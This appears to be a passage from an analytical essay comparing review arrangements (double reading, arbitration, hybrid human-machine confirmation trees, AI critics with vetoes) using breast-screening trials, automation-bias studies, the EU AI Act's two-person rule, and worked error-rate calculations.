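*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second reader added to the screening of 99,013 women when neither reader knew the other's verdict. The second reader found another 82 cancers and caused another 530 unnecessary recalls, or about 6.5 per cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. The second reading is worthwhile if finding one of these cancers justifies about 6.5 unnecessary recalls and 1,200 extra readings.

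*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that in Europe a third reader, the arbiter, typically decides when the first two disagree, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States. With a single arbiter, the decision is the one that two of the three readers support. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group, and some also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall.

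The results fit the theory. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covered 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but after arbitration the programme recalled only 4.08%. It still found more cancers than the first reader would have found alone, because only the second reader caught 627 of the 7,055. Those 627 cancers were on average smaller and less aggressive, so missing one may do less harm than missing a typical cancer. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) also found that double reading with arbitration increased detection and reduced recalls.

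Arbiters sometimes dismiss real cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* followed 487,118 screenings in Norway. Afterwards, 911 women received a diagnosis of interval cancer, which appears between screening rounds. In 117 of these cases, the programme had dismissed an earlier alarm. In another 735, neither reader had raised an alarm. Some of those cancers would have been invisible at the time, but others were probably hard for both readers to see.

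### AI-supported screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden used an AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

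This applies the selective second veto. Earlier studies of the same AI had found that 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were among the tenth of examinations with the top score, so these cancers were 60 to 80 times as common there as in the rest. Removing the second reader from the other nine-tenths saves a lot of work and, if the scores are reliable, loses little protection.

The results were:

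| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women given the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,000) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Readings per woman (first 80,000) | 1.16 | 2.08 |

The interval-cancer figures come from the trial's final analysis of almost 106,000 women, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading did not cause many more interval cancers, but not that it prevented any. AI-supported reading did find more cancers at screening, with 44%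 fewer readings.

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that none of the trial's three analyses was designed to measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It is also hard to tell which part of the procedure helped. The AI determined the number of readers and showed them where to look, and radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. For those women, radiologists had to justify clearing rather than recalling, the reverse of what happened to NASA's engineers.

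Other studies gave the AI different roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% CI 1.00 to 1.09). In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support increased detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1.03 million screenings, found no overall difference in detection or recalls between AI-supported and conventional double reading. An organisation should therefore not expect every use of AI to increase detection as much as it did in MASAI.

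### What the arbiter does with the AI's alarm

An AI that makes different mistakes from radiologists is useful only if someone acts on its correct alarms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with records from two British screening centres. They replaced the second reader's original verdict with an AI's and asked pairs of radiologists and other trained readers to arbitrate. They followed the women for 39 months, so they could count cancers that no one had found at the original screening.

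| | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after arbitration | Person and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women given the all-clear | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

When either alarm was enough to flag a case, the AI raised the share of cancers flagged by almost ten percentage points but also caused more false alarms. Arbitration removed nearly all of both increases. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. They may have had good reason, given what they could see. Among the 84 women whose cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 cases and only the cancer in another 24.

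Using the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Having a human break ties made the AI safe to use but lost most of the early detection it could have provided. Giving the AI's alarm more weight would preserve more of that early detection, but would also lead to more healthy women being recalled.

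### When everyone has seen the AI's answer

Reviewers can also trust an AI too much, and adding a second person may not correct this. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared individuals with two-person crews who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training people about this bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported events.

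More recent evidence comes mostly from medicine. Sánchez's October 2026 review describes experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a trial in which bad advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Relying on AI may also weaken people's own skills. In one study, after doctors began using AI routinely, the share of colonoscopies in which they detected precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez warns that these findings come from single studies or weak designs, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

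Doctors can also ignore good advice. In another trial in the review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is several years old, but getting people to use an AI's correct answers may become a bigger problem as the AI improves.

Two reviewers in series who both trust the AI can approve more bad outputs than one reviewer who checks everything. Suppose that the AI presents all 1,000 outputs in the running example as sound, and that half of them, including half of the 100 bad ones, are so convincing that both reviewers approve them without checking. If they judge the rest independently, they approve 52 bad outputs. They would have approved 4 if they had independently checked everything, and a single reviewer who checked everything would have approved 20.

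In classification tasks, reviewers can give their own answer before they see the AI's. In the MASAI trial, however, radiologists knew the AI's risk score from the start, and the second reader also saw the first reader's verdict. The trial still had good results, which suggests that an accurate AI can improve average results even when reviewers are not independent. This lack of independence is most dangerous on the cases the AI gets wrong.

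If the AI wrote the item, the reviewers cannot avoid seeing its answer. An organisation can still hide the AI's explanation and stated confidence, or ask one reviewer to work out the key facts from the original documents before reading the draft. It can also check whether reviewers are looking at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this for an AI reviewer that checks financial briefs containing at most one planted error. The study counts how many lines of the companies' accounts the reviewer looks up.

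### A person, a machine and a tie-breaker

In the hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues propose, a person and a machine decide separately before a second person breaks any tie, which protects the first judgement from this influence. When people are right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m and all mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

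The three terms cover the outcomes where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the machine is wrong and the second person corrects it, and where only the first person is wrong and the second agrees with the machine. The average number of people per case is 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)].

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and uses an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority of three people, with the third called only to break ties, is right 78.4% of the time and uses an average of 2.42 people. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time. With people this accurate, the tree is more accurate than the machine only if the machine is right less than about 84.5% of the time, which is how often two people are right when they agree. Above that level, when two people overrule the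 machine, the machine is more likely to be right than they are.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining decisions that people and machines had already made:

| Task | Cases | Human decisions | Machine | Gain over a human majority, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermatoscope | 100 | 15,700 | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 14,500 | Image classifier | 8.5 |
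| Deepfake videos | 54 | 1,347 | Image classifier | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 20,000 | Formula using age and past crimes | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 1,055 | Statistical forecasts | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 21,302 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The saving in human decisions was smallest in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and largest for rearrests. The tree also beat majorities of up to 15 people in all six datasets. One reason is that people's decisions were usually more similar to one another's than to the machine's, so the machine's decision was more independent than another person's would have been. Rearrest was the exception, and the gain there was smallest.

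However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on every task. Current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap is probably wider now. Berger and colleagues defend the tree for other reasons, such as accountability, public trust and protection against unexpected failures. These are reasonable, especially the last, but we cannot tell from average accuracy on a few hundred past cases how well people would catch a rare failure.

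A designer can make the tree favour either error by choosing how much evidence the machine requires before it flags a case. If the machine flags every case, a flag from either person is enough for the tree to flag it. If the machine flags none, both people must flag a case for the tree to do so. In every dataset, at least one setting between these extremes caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than a majority vote of three people.

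The same property causes a problem when an AI wrote the output. If the organisation counts the AI as having approved its own work, one person's approval settles the matter and a rejection only sends the output to a second person. This is parallel review, which produces 36 false approvals in the running example instead of 10. To avoid this, the machine's vote has to come from a separate checker that can reject the output.

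### Two people for every match

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk remote biometric identification system, such as one that looks for wanted faces in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each reviewer can therefore veto a match, and each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The hybrid confirmation tree would not satisfy this rule, because one person and the machine can decide a case without a second person.

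The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint lock. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Two vetoes make sense here because most matches may be wrong. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people. If it recognises nine of them and wrongly matches one in every thousand other faces, about 100 of its 109 matches are false. If the reviewers have the usual error rates, a second veto then reduces harm unless missing a wanted person is at least about 20 times as bad as acting on a false match. The exceptions are harder to justify on these grounds, because a false match can lead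 the police to arrest an innocent person.

The law requires separate verification by two people, but both start from the same match. If the system has found someone who closely resembles the suspect, both may make the same mistake. They would provide better protection if they compared the faces without first seeing the system's confidence score, such as "98% match".

### AI critics with vetoes

Organisations can save human time by letting other AIs veto an output before a person sees it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis in which a person approves a plan, AI agents carry it out, and AI critics check the code, charts and final result. Any critic can reject work within its own area and send it back for another attempt. The agents and critics use models from different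 companies.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed the critics on the first attempt. The code and chart critics led to successful corrections in another 344, and the critic of the final output did so in 7 more. Users rejected the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. In the sessions that needed correction, the extra attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits that customers paid for.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who work for the company that built the system, conclude that the critics reduced the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. Their calculation counts every veto as correct and every result that a user accepted as sound. They acknowledge that they could not measure how often the critics rejected good work. Users may also have missed mistakes, as the physicians did. Repeated attempts also give a bad result several chances to get through, as resubmissions do.

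A smaller test had a known answer, a 40-dollar discrepancy between some invoices and an expense report. The system with critics found it in 18 of 20 trials, and a single AI found it in 6 of 10. Asking the single AI to verify its own work made the results worse, because in three of five trials it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. With so few trials, luck could explain much of the difference.

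More reviewers find more errors, at least if one reviewer's objection is enough to reject a passage. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the test doesn't show how many sound passages the combined reviewers would also have rejected. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* likewise finds that AI judges are particularly bad at noticing what is missing from clinical notes, whereas physicians who checked patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. A human reviewer may therefore contribute more by looking for missing information than by repeating the AI reviewers' work.

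Critics can also advise people instead of vetoing. In *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), AI checkers look for flaws in economic models, and a researcher decides what to do about them. The checkers diagnose problems but do not certify that work is correct, because they may be wrong themselves. Two evaluators who did not know which version they were reading preferred the checked work in four of five tasks. In the fifth, the checked version had oversimplified the economics without fixing the main errors. Advice limits the damage from a mistaken critic, but every warning takes up the researcher's time.

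### A second veto or a tie-breaker

For 1,000 outputs of which 10 are bad, the arrangements compare as follows if all reviewers, including the AI checker, have the usual error rates and make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | False rejections | False approvals | Human reviews | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 99 | 2 | 1,000 | – |
| Two people in series | 188 | 0.4 | 1,893 | Breast screening: more cancers found, more false alarms |
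| Two of three people, all voting | 28 | 1.0 | 3,000 | The six datasets: less accurate than the tree |
| Two people and a human tie-breaker | 28 | 1.0 | 2,181 | Breast screening: more cancers found, fewer recalls |
| An AI checker, one person and a human tie-breaker | 28 | 1.0 | 1,181 | The six datasets, and Warren and colleagues' arbitration study |

The tie-breaker again saves work without changing decisions, and replacing one person with an AI checker saves another 1,000 human reviews. Two people in series do less harm than any of these two-of-three rules only if the cost ratio exceeds about 251, or 22.8 if 10% of outputs are bad.

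An organisation can use different arrangements for different outputs. In the earlier example, one bad output in a hundred does as much harm as 10,000 false rejections. Total harm is 230 if two people in series review every output, and 137 if the AI checker and tie-breaker do. If two people must approve the 50 outputs that could be disastrous and the AI checker and tie-breaker handle the other 950, total harm falls to 81, with about 1,220 human reviews. The evidence for the tie-breaker comes mostly from images and forecasts with a definite right answer. For letters, code and other written work, an organisation would first have to plant some bad outputs and count how many its own reviewers catch.
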